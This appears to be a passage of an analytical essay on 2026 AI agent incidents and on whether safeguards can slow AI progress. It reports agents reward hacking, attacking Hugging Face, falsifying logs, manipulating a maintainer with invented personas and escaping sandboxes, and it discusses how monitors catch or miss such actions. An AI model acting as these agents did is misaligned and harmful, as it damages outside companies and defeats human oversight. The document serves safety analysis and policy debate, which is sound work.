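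On 8 July, agents got around both restrictions through a shared service that supplied them with software. Three outside investigators, two from METR and one from Redwood Research, later spent six days at OpenAI studying what followed. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged over 70,000 messages and files on an improvised message board by 13 July. About 700 of them took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. They ran code on dozens of its servers, collected passwords to its internal systems and copied private code.

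Most of the tens of thousands of agents that OpenAI had launched never joined the board. Those that did usually had a task that no OpenAI model had ever solved. Such tasks made up 22% of the test (198 of 898) but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board.

Within hours, agents had worked out how to produce the flags without solving the tasks. But their written reasoning shows that they expected OpenAI's scoring program to check how they had obtained the flags, and they attacked Hugging Face mainly for clues about the scoring. The program made no such check, so the agents gained nothing from the attack. Their behavior is an extreme case of reward hacking, in which an AI system gets a high score in a way its designers didn't intend.

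Some agents objected. One paused after writing that harming a real company was outside its task. When another agent posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, the first resumed as if someone in charge had given permission. Others left the board, and a few tried to stop the transfer of private data. The objectors had no authority over the other agents, and the attack continued.

### Who noticed, and when

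Hugging Face noticed the break-in before OpenAI did and announced it on 16 July. OpenAI got in touch the next day, but only as a customer asking whether its own data was safe. On 19 July, a security tool at OpenAI flagged unusual activity in the company's own systems, which agents were also attacking. The next day, staff found Hugging Face passwords among the agents' files. According to the programmer Simon Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, they learned that OpenAI was responsible when they asked Hugging Face to cancel the passwords and heard that it had already done so. That was nine days after agents first ran code on Hugging Face's servers.

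OpenAI had received several earlier warnings. The table follows the timeline in OpenAI's technical report.

| Date in 2026 | What people at OpenAI learned | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An internal team saw an agent using an earlier message board, and agents reaching the internet | The leaders who handled the July outage were still unaware of the board |
| 27 June | A security alert led staff to the test, where agents were using the software service as a message board | Staff on call advised that the test did not need to stop |
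| 5 July | Agents had overloaded the software service and gained administrator access to it | Engineers rebuilt the service, and the tests resumed on 7 July |
| 19 July | A security alert pointed to unusual activity in OpenAI's own systems | Staff began stopping the tests about five and a half hours later |

Supervision works only if the supervisor sees the action, and this was the most obvious condition missing. OpenAI already had monitors that read models' chains of thought and covered most of its internal coding work, but it didn't run them on these tests.

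That can't be the whole explanation, because on 27 June, two weeks before the break-in, people knew that agents in the test were communicating through a channel that should not have existed. They misjudged how serious this was. The tool that raised the alert could not stop anything itself, so one mistaken human decision made the alert useless.

Speed was a problem too. In the hours between the alert on 19 July and the first shutdowns, agents read 956 stored secrets, such as passwords, and gained administrator access to a research cluster.

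The test on 27 June continued because nobody had shown that it was dangerous. OpenAI has since decided that, after the most severe alerts, staff should pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. The company also wants to make shutdown fully automatic for severe problems, which would remove the delay but make false alarms more disruptive.

### What the monitors would have caught

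After the incident, OpenAI tried its safeguards on records of the agents' actions. It says the chain-of-thought monitoring it now uses would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. In preliminary experiments, an automatic reviewer from its coding tool, Codex, would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in every run OpenAI tested.

These results are encouraging, but OpenAI had improved its monitors' ability to spot this kind of behaviour by studying this incident, so their success is unsurprising. A fairer test would use an incident that the monitors' designers had never seen.

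Still, a monitor doesn't need to be very accurate to detect an attack this large. If it catches half of all harmful actions and its misses are independent, the chance that it misses ten in a row is about one in a thousand, and hundreds of agents working for days take far more than ten harmful actions. But it would miss a single disastrous command half the time, and it could miss every harmful action if agents learned to hide them.

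The agents tried to falsify their records because they expected the scoring program to read those records. Wijk and colleagues found that about 7% of the transcripts they evaluated showed some commands that differed from the ones that had run, though always on a small scale. OpenAI says that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs that its scoring programs and monitors ultimately receive. Both statements could be true if the monitors use a separate record. If so, that record is an important safeguard, because a supervisor that relies on an agent's own account of its actions is easy to fool.

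OpenAI also found that agents were over 100 times less likely to attack outside systems when they had the same instructions and surrounding software as its customers' versions. As a rough estimate, the same reduction would have cut the number of attackers in July from 700 to about seven, and those few might never have found one another. This safeguard makes agents less inclined to misbehave, so it doesn't show that a supervisor can stop an agent that is already misbehaving.

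Anthropic's catch rates for Claude Code's auto mode are more precise than "most", but they cover only single agents doing ordinary programming, so we can't infer from them how a monitor would perform against hundreds of agents working together.

### The UK institute's 122 runs

AISI's *Incident Report* describes a test later the same month in which agents built on seven models had to solve a hacking challenge on a simulated network. In 10 of the 122 runs, agents went beyond the test and targeted real people and organisations. AISI counted 19 such actions. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them, and GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model that also took part in the Hugging Face attack, took the other two.

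The actions occurred in nine of Mythos 5's 43 runs (about 21%) and one of Sol's 35 (3%), in which Sol took two actions. But most of the 19 actions were part of one sustained effort by a single agent, so they are much weaker evidence of how often such behaviour occurs than 19 independent cases would be.

An agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project. It invented several people and used them to press the project's maintainer to approve the code. When someone challenged the code in public, the agent edited its earlier posts to make them look harmless. The maintainer refused to approve the code, and AISI has found no evidence of real harm.

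AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access and switched off the developers' filters against dangerous hacking. It had not told them to leave real people alone, because it thought well-trained models wouldn't need that instruction. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions also made the challenge seem to have no legitimate solution. This mistake can't fully explain the behaviour, since some agents acted the same way when they had everything they needed. AISI isn't yet sure when the agent understood that its actions affected the real world, or how far it treated them as part of a fictional test.

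The unsanctioned actions began on 25 July. AISI noticed them on the 28th, when its general security monitoring flagged unusual data leaving a test machine. Within an hour of the alert, staff had ended every run and isolated the machines. AISI was not monitoring the test itself as it ran, and it now plans to add a monitor that can block actions as they happen.

The maintainer's refusal was a success for ordinary human review, which Timothy Lee recommends when he compares agents to employees. One objection to Lee was that a capable agent might persuade people to approve its plans. This agent used invented people to try to persuade the maintainer, and it failed. But this was only one maintainer, and AISI admits that the margin between failure and success was narrow in several cases.

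### Agents that reported the cheats

The objections raised during the Hugging Face attack suggest that agents might also supervise one another without being assigned the job. Google DeepMind saw something like this in a simulated research community of 100 agents. In *A case study on emergent cheating and whistleblowing in autonomous research swarms*, on the discussion site Tildes, skybrian quotes the paper, which says that the agents worked on 71 mathematical conjectures. They could share results, message one another and post on a public board. Cheating began when they reached the harder problems.

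According to The Next Web's *100 DeepMind agents were told not to cheat. 14% did anyway*, a quarter of the agents objected to the cheating, although nobody had asked them to look for it. One audited the shared results and wrote to three others, "I am appalled to inform you that we have been swindled!" Another confirmed that the loophole worked, declined to use it, warned everyone and filed a bug report. Some organised a boycott or demanded that the organisers take credit away from the cheats.

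More agents objected to the cheating than took part in it, and at least one described the problem precisely. But as skybrian points out, nobody was monitoring their complaints, so the cheating continued. A person who read the complaints during the experiment could have closed the loophole.

Honest agents by themselves may have little influence on the others. *Do Machines Learn Deviance From Their Peers?* (2026) tested this with 420 teams of agents built on seven models. In each team, one agent posted an honest message, posted a dishonest one or stayed silent. When it stayed silent, 63% of its teammates cheated, compared with 56% when its message was honest and 66% when it was dishonest.

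About two-thirds of the honest peer's effect came from one model, DeepSeek V4 Pro, whose cheating fell from 78% to 45%. The differences between models were much larger than the honest peer's effect, ranging from two Claude models that never cheated to GPT-5.6 Sol, which cheated every time. Sol's agents never read their peer's message, so the experiment can't show whether it would have influenced them. A company that wants honest teams of agents would apparently gain more from choosing the right model than from adding an honest peer, at least on tasks like these.

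### Whether the agents went rogue

Headlines about these incidents described AI going rogue. Ken Archer, who works on responsible AI at Microsoft, and Nobel Suhendra, an Oxford student of AI alignment, reject that description. Archer and Suhendra (2026), in *The AIs Are Not Going Rogue*, argue roughly as follows:

1. A rogue AI is supposed to be generally intelligent and yet pursue an instruction literally, whatever damage this does.
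2. General intelligence includes the ability to step back and question a plan when the world shows that it makes no sense.
3. So a generally intelligent system would not follow an instruction so mindlessly.
4. Language models lack this ability, because they only extend the "plot" that their earlier text has set in motion.
5. So incidents like the Hugging Face attack show the limits of AI's generality and are not evidence of rogue AI.

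The attack fits this description quite well. Agents kept working for days to satisfy a check that didn't exist. Adrien Carreira of Hugging Face also thought the agent "wasn't trying to break things" and found it fairly cautious (Fortune, 2026).

Step 4 is harder to reconcile with the agents that left after writing that the attack was wrong. Archer and Suhendra could reply that those agents were extending a different plot, in which a conscientious character refuses. But if every refusal counts as extending a plot, it's hard to see what behaviour could show that a model had questioned its plan.

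The definition of intelligence in step 2 also includes good judgment, but people who are intelligent by any ordinary standard sometimes pursue a ruinous plan to the end. A system that can find unknown software flaws and coordinate hundreds of other systems is dangerous whether or not it meets that definition. Archer and Suhendra accept that such systems pose risks. If they are right that models can't step back from a bad plan, supervision is more important, because someone else has to intervene.

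Heidy Khlaaf, a former OpenAI safety engineer, dislikes the word "rogue" for a different reason. In AI Now Institute's *What really happened when OpenAI bots escaped a cybersecurity test*, she says it lets OpenAI avoid responsibility for neglecting basic engineering practices that "could have perfectly prevented this incident". The warnings that OpenAI missed support much of her criticism. "Perfectly" seems too strong, because the agents used previously unknown software flaws, though more layers of protection might have contained them. Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism* sensibly replies that companies can be responsible for their models and still not fully control them.

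### Whether people can oversee a swarm

The management scholar Thomas Davenport is more worried about the human supervisors. He has long argued for keeping people involved, including in an essay titled *We're Screwed If We Don't Stay in the Agentic AI Loop*. But in June 2026, before the Hugging Face attack, he said that agents work so much faster than people that human review is often "very cursory". Shimabukuro (2026) reports the remark in an account of a business symposium at MIT.

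During the attack, the agents produced 70,000 messages and files in five days. Reading them at half a minute each would take about 580 hours, or a full working week for 15 people. The agents' transcripts were far longer. The investigators had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable.

But people can oversee a swarm without reading everything it writes. The staff on call on 27 June could have stopped the test without reading another message. At AISI, people who had seen only a fraction of what the agents were doing shut everything down within an hour. Mondaq's *AI Agents Shouldn't Go Where Humans Cannot See* agrees that people can't keep up with the most advanced agents, and proposes supervising them through systems that turn incomprehensible activity into clear warnings, as factory safety systems do. The people who receive those warnings could still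 suffer from approval fatigue.

### What the incidents show about step 2

None of these incidents was a singularity. No agent designed a more capable successor, and AI progress did not speed up as a result. If anything, OpenAI's later pauses slowed it. People regained control in every case by ordinary means. By 25 July, OpenAI had stopped all training and use of the model that drove the attack.

Step 2 of the claim is that supervisory agents and other safeguards can stop agents from acting outside human control. The evidence for this is decent where a person or program examined an action before it took effect, as the maintainer did. For large groups of agents, the evidence is mostly OpenAI's tests on old records, and no published case shows a monitor stopping such a group during an attack.

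The July agents were easy to detect in that they overloaded a shared service, left tens of thousands of messages behind and wrote openly about their plans. They aimed their deceptions at the scoring program, and OpenAI found little evidence that they tried to deceive human reviewers. Agents trying to hide from people would probably leave fewer signs. In a personal post on the blog Planned Obsolescence, one of the outside investigators called the attack a major warning shot and possibly the last.

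The incident is stronger evidence against step 3, which says that safeguards will be in place wherever agents need them. OpenAI had suitable monitors and knew it was testing dangerous abilities with other protections removed, but it left the monitors off.

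## Whether stopping harmful actions also limits the pace

If OpenAI had switched on its monitors in July and they had stopped every attack, its researchers would have kept working on the next model, probably without the pauses that followed the attacks. The claim that safeguards will prevent a singularity depends on step 1, which says that a singularity could happen only through agents acting outside human control. If research authorised by companies can lead to runaway progress, even safeguards that stop every harmful action might not slow it.

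### Improvement without a disobedient agent

The engineer K. Eric Drexler described such a process in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), a report for Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute. Earlier writers had often pictured an intelligence explosion as one agent improving itself. Drexler starts from the way companies develop AI, and his argument goes roughly like this:

1. AI research consists of many tasks, such as designing, training and testing systems.
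2. Companies can automate these tasks with a variety of specialised systems.
3. Better systems speed up the research, and the research produces better systems.
4. So AI technology can improve at a rising pace although no single agent improves itself.

Drexler calls the result "comprehensive AI services", systems that together can do any task, including developing new services. Agents would be one kind of product among others, and progress wouldn't depend on them.

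For example, one system might suggest changes to a training program, a second write the code, a third run the experiments and a fourth summarise the results for a person who decides what to train next. Each finishes its task and stops. A supervisory agent watching all four would find no harmful action to block, yet a year later the company might have replaced each system with a better one that the others helped to build.

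Companies now use agents for much of this work, so Drexler's account doesn't describe 2026 exactly. But agents can speed up research without misbehaving. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the company's engineers ship eight times as much code per quarter as they did on average from 2021 to 2025. The amount of code is a poor measure of progress, but Anthropic wanted that code. METR's doubled pace also came from work the company had asked for.

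Drexler meant his account partly as reassurance. He distinguishes taking part in research from guiding and monitoring it, which people can do outside the main research loop. He concludes that human oversight need not slow basic research, although applications that act on the world raise other concerns. If he is right, a company could supervise its research well and still produce an intelligence explosion. He still warns that AI services could empower bad actors and make dangerous agents easier to build.

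Someone defending step 1 could reply that well-behaved systems stop when people tell them to, so the growth they produce would stay under human control and wouldn't be a singularity under the popular definition. People who worry mainly about speed have good reason to want safeguards on actions too, because an order to halt is useless if agents can evade it. But someone still has to give the order in time, even if doing so might badly hurt their own company. The reply also fails under Good's definition, because obedient machines can design better machines too.

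### Human review as a brake

Some safeguards slow research as a side effect because they depend on people, who work more slowly than AI. In the earlier example of a 100-day research cycle, suppose people spend their ten days approving experiments and checking results. If AI makes the other 90 days of work ten times faster, the cycle takes 10 + 9 = 19 days, and research goes about 5.3 times as fast as before.

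Review now takes more than half of the cycle, so it is the obvious place to save time. If the company hands approval to a supervisory agent that is also ten times faster, the whole cycle takes ten days and research goes ten times as fast.

| Speed-up of the other work | Overall speed-up with human review | Overall speed-up if a supervisory agent speeds up review equally |
|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 1.8 times | 2 times |
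| 10 times | 5.3 times | 10 times |
| 100 times | 9.2 times | 100 times |
| 1,000 times | 9.9 times | 1,000 times |

Human review caps the overall speed-up at ten times, and replacing human reviewers with a supervisory agent removes that limit. This is a problem for the claim that safeguards will prevent a singularity, which relies on supervisory agents because people can't keep up with AI. A supervisory agent might also catch more harmful actions, as Anthropic's classifier did when it caught far more dangerous commands than people did. Replacing human reviewers could then make the agents' actions safer and also speed up their research.

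The example assumes that everything else waits while people review. If agents can run one experiment while people check another, human review causes less delay, so replacing it saves less time. But with a fixed number of reviewers, a queue will form once agents run experiments faster than the reviewers can check them.

However, Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports that OpenAI's stricter security requirements after the July attack caused significant costs and delays to its research. OpenAI also expanded its monitoring, using classifiers to inspect a model's internal activity at every token. The classifiers pass anything suspicious to automated investigators, which examine the agent's actions and any available reasoning. OpenAI estimates that this monitoring adds about 20% to the computing power needed to run the monitored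 models.

With a fixed number of chips for running research agents, a company with this monitoring overhead could run about 17% fewer of them. In the simple model of AI research, having fewer agents at each level of software slows progress but doesn't change r, the returns to research. If λ is 1, each doubling of software efficiency takes 20% longer. With an r of 1.2, ten doublings would take about 34 months instead of 28. Each doubling would still be shorter than the one before, so runaway growth would still happen, only a little later. To prevent it, monitoring would have to use a growing share of the total compute.

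A safeguard can also trigger a halt, as OpenAI's new rule for severe alerts is meant to do. A halt can slow research much more than running a monitor does, but it happens only when an agent does something that looks dangerous. There will be fewer alerts, and so fewer halts, if developers make their agents better behaved or if agents get better at hiding what they do.

### What the pauses of 2026 slowed

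OpenAI's pauses are the best evidence that a failure of safeguards can slow development. In August, the company announced that it had stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for deployment, while it secured its research systems and expanded monitoring. Heath (2026) also reported in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* that the company was moving resources to safety. The largest planned run stayed on hold longer, but smaller training runs and evaluations continued.

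The second pause began in September, after a research model used a configuration error to gain limited access to the internet. The pause covered training and internal use of OpenAI's most advanced models. According to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Resumes Advanced AI Training Following Security Strengthenings*, it lasted 11 days, and OpenAI resumed on 1 October.

Together, the two pauses lasted about 25 days. If capabilities double every four months, that is about a fifth of a doubling. The true delay could be shorter, because some work continued, or longer, because Help Net Security reported in August that many projects were still waiting for secure systems to run on. These were one-off delays, and OpenAI went back to training more capable models after each pause.

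OpenAI used the second pause to have teams of AI agents try to break out of their restricted environments. The agents found ways to escape their sandboxes and reach the internet through previously unknown flaws. OpenAI fixed these flaws and said it had found no route that agents could trivially exploit while hiding from its monitors. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that METR and Redwood Research had found other weaknesses in a review earlier in the year, including one that could have let hundreds of an agent's actions go unmonitored. OpenAI said it had fixed every weakness affecting its production safeguards, but METR and Redwood had not verified this. The pause probably made OpenAI's agents easier to contain, though outsiders have little evidence of how much.

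Reuters, citing The Wall Street Journal, reported in September that OpenAI had also shelved the planned October public release of GPT-6.1 Astra after the model failed to stay reliably within its authorised scope in internal tests. Shelving a release keeps a model from customers, but the developer may still be able to use it for research. The decision could slow progress indirectly by reducing the revenue the company has to buy chips.

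Anthropic's most recent delay is different because no incident triggered it. On 30 November, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had postponed pretraining of its next generation of models from November to January at the earliest. Pretraining is the first and most expensive stage of training, in which a model acquires its basic abilities. Constantin reports in *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (2026) that Anthropic wants the time to protect the new models from theft and improve their alignment, and will wait longer if it isn't satisfied by January. It has also paused general releases of new frontier models until it has better classifiers for detecting misuse.

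Anthropic had already moved dozens of technical staff from improving capabilities to safety and security, and is now moving more than 100 others. These moves could slow research even after the delay ends. However, UA.News' *A six-week pause and a "cap" on superintelligence* (2026) notes that Anthropic's smaller research projects continue, which will make up for part of the lost time.

Amodei calls a six-week delay "very substantial" because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. The delay substantially affects Anthropic's position in the race, but it matters much less for the overall pace of AI. If progress then resumes at its old rate, each new model arrives six weeks later than it would have, but the intervals between models stay the same. Nobody could measure even that effect by early December, because the postponed training had not begun.

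### A minimum time between generations

Anthropic's other new measure could affect the pace of progress. For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, the company will not use it for research to improve future models. Amodei describes this as an experiment. According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026), the wait is meant to slow recursive self-improvement and could get longer.

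Toby Ord's work on generation times shows why the length of a mandatory waiting period matters, because the wait sets a minimum generation time. Suppose training took no time and each generation was twice as capable as the last. With a 14-day wait, 26 generations would fit into a year, and capabilities could grow about 67 million-fold. With a 90-day wait, only four would fit, and capabilities could grow 16-fold.

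Training takes time, and older models can keep helping during the wait. Anthropic finished its last three internal models a month or two apart. A two-week wait would have delayed the help from each one without changing much else. Under a 90-day wait, Anthropic's researchers would have spent most of October working with a model from July or earlier. The longer wait would weaken the feedback loop much more.

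The rule needs a clear definition of "new model". Companies can keep improving a model after its main training, and each update may be too small to count as an advance on its own. An outside evaluator would also have to check which models the company's researchers were using.

Most of the duties attached to Anthropic's threshold for dramatic acceleration concern security and monitoring. Luisa Rodriguez, a podcast host at 80,000 Hours, reports that by the time it reached the threshold, Anthropic planned to have made its AI much harder to steal and to be monitoring everything happening inside its own AI development. She takes "much harder to steal" to mean security that could stop the world's best-resourced hackers. A company could do all of this and still develop AI at twice its old pace. Anthropic has since said in an IPO filing that it has crossed the threshold, and at that point said only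 that it was evaluating the implications. The 14-day wait, which came weeks later, goes further because it restricts research even when nobody has stolen a model and no agent has misbehaved.

Requiring human approval for certain research decisions could also limit the pace, as the ten days of review did in the 100-day example. But the rule would have to require the reviewer to be a person, or a company could satisfy it with a fast supervisory agent. It would also have to ensure that reviewers spent enough time on each decision, since approving everything within seconds would hardly slow the research.

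### Amodei's plans for the whole industry

Amodei had argued for slowing down in his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on 12 September 2026. His reasons were that AI's contribution to its own development had made progress drastically faster since about the summer, and that a more capable swarm with the same faults as July's could do catastrophic damage. He used "pacing" to mean slowing the growth of capabilities enough to give companies time to align and safeguard their models, without stopping training or technical progress.

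People who had worked for Amodei were also growing concerned. Singh (2026), in *Anthropic CEO Amodei sounds alarm, urges slowdown in AI development*, reports that Jacob Coxon and Joe Benton resigned. Coxon said that companies were racing towards self-improving superintelligence, and Benton thought they were underinvesting in safety.

The essay proposed three steps, each binding more developers than the last. First, a company would give outside evaluators the kind of access its employees have. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of unchecked progress. Third, democratic governments would seek agreements with authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed to the first step, and OpenAI said it would do the same.

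Embedded evaluators make it possible to check whether a company is keeping a promise to slow down, though they don't slow research by themselves. thezvi doubts that companies have given evaluators all the access they promised, because the companies have intellectual property to hide. Without that access, evaluators would find it hard to verify a limit on how a company uses its models internally.

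In a September essay, Amodei treated a speed limit on self-improvement as something for countries to negotiate. A Bulgarian summary of the essay, 24 Chasa's *Развитието на най-мощните модели с изкуствен интелект трябва да се забави*, lists four possible levels of international agreement: a ban on clearly dangerous uses, shared tests before release, a limit on the speed of self-improvement, and a broader slowdown or pause. Amodei thought the fourth was unlikely soon because it would be hard to verify and some countries might cheat.

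By the end of November, he wanted American law to limit the speed of AI progress. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) proposes legislation based on five principles. Three would require companies to assess risks, submit their models to tests and audits, and admit embedded evaluators. The other two would limit pace directly, by restricting how fast AI could improve itself and, more generally, how fast the most advanced models could progress.

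The first two could still slow a company down. According to UA.News, developers would have to assess the risks before each training run and before using a new model internally, and a regulator could forbid the release of a model it judged too dangerous. The delay would depend on how demanding the assessments were. thezvi supports the principles but worries that companies could game the risk reports, and that testing and auditing may not be enforceable. He points out that Anthropic already has one safety framework for California's AI law and another for its own use.

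Amodei considers stopping AI development altogether both infeasible and undesirable. He believes that companies can build AI safely, and he doesn't want authoritarian states to build it first. If he is wrong about safety, a speed limit might only delay a disaster. But people could use the extra time to discover that he was wrong, and he says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that safe AI was impossible.

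### An accord and a cap on computing power

In September, President Trump and six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which is broader than any one company's policy. Amodei says it advocates industry-wide steps similar to embedded evaluators. The Associated Press reported that it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. The accord is voluntary, and none of these measures caps how fast capabilities may grow. An auditor might find a reason to slow down, but the company would still decide whether to do so.

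Anthony Aguirre, a physicist and co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, proposes a much stricter limit in *Keep the Future Human* (2025). He suggests legal caps on computing power, for example 10²⁷ operations to train a model and 10²⁰ operations per second to run it. The caps would apply no matter how well the model behaved.

But capabilities could keep growing under a fixed cap on computing power for training. If better software doubles the efficiency of training every 4.5 months, developers could get about six times as much out of the same computing power after a year. A government that wanted to hold capabilities steady would have to keep lowering the cap. Still, a cap would remove one major source of growth, and it could also slow software progress if researchers need large experiments to find better methods. Governments would also find computing power easier to check than research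 decisions, since advanced chips come from only a few manufacturers and large data centres are hard to hide.

The table shows what each measure had done by early December 2026.

| Measure | What it limits | Whom it binds | Effect on pace |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's August pause | Some training of its latest models | OpenAI, by choice | Two weeks, longer for the largest run |
| OpenAI's September pause | Training and internal use of its most advanced models | OpenAI, by choice | 11 days |
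| Shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra | Public release | OpenAI, by choice | Unclear |
| Anthropic's threshold duties | Theft and unmonitored development | Anthropic, under its own policy | None apparent |
| Anthropic's postponed training | Start of pretraining for its next models | Anthropic, by choice | At least six weeks, not yet over |
| Anthropic's 14-day wait | Use of its newest models in research | Anthropic, by choice | Too early to tell |
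| White House accord | Gaps in companies' internal controls | Six companies, voluntarily | None apparent |
| Amodei's proposed law | Risks, and the speed of self-improvement | Nobody yet | None |
| Aguirre's caps | Computing power | Nobody yet | None |

### Why one company cannot slow the frontier for long

Every measure in the table that has slowed anything applies to only one company. Suppose the leading company is three months ahead of its nearest rival and cuts its pace in half. The rival continues at its own pace and catches up after six months. From then on, the most capable models come from the rival, and the frontier is three months behind where it would otherwise have been. If the leader had stopped completely, the rival would have caught up after three months, and the delay would also be three months.

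If rivals keep their old pace, a company that slows down alone can delay the frontier by no more than its lead, which severely limits what Anthropic can achieve by itself. According to Constantin, a day before Amodei announced the delay, Google DeepMind had credited self-improvement for a leap in its Gemini models.

Rivals may slow down too, though. If they have been learning from the leader's models and publications, they will have less to copy when it slows. Amodei acknowledges that being ahead accelerates the field. He also believes that good practices spread because people choose employers who follow them, so other companies adopt them to compete for staff. OpenAI, for example, followed another company in promising to admit embedded evaluators, but that is a much smaller sacrifice than slowing down.

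Safeguards on actions depend less on what other companies do than limits on pace do. A company that stops its agents from attacking outsiders makes those outsiders safer even if its rivals do nothing, but slowing its research alone may give the world only a few more weeks or months. Companies therefore have a reason to keep investing in safeguards while they wait for others to agree to a limit on pace.

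A law could bind all American developers, but people disagree about who should write it. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, asks whether the AI industry should be allowed to police itself, and notes that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares when Amodei called for a slowdown. A rule that slowed every company equally might help the leader keep its lead. That is a good reason for a government to set the limit, but it doesn't show that a limit would fail to slow AI. It also doesn't explain why Anthropic would delay its own training, which gives its rivals time to catch up. Amodei himself says nobody should trust self-regulation by large technology companies as a complete solution.

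American law would not bind Chinese developers. Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that Trump rejected the September proposal, saying "whoever wins AI wins". China's Global Times described the proposal as an attempt to hold back Chinese AI and preserve American dominance. Altman and Brockman note in OpenAI's November essay that countries have a growing stake in developing the most capable systems, which gives each a reason not to slow down first.

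If Chinese companies are six months behind and keep their pace, a law that slowed only American companies could delay the world's frontier by at most six months. Amodei would therefore combine limits at home with export restrictions on advanced chips, which slow Chinese developers without their consent. thezvi thinks the American lead is larger than Amodei suggests, which would let the United States slow down for longer before China caught up. After that, slowing the frontier further would require China's agreement or even tighter restrictions on its chip supply.
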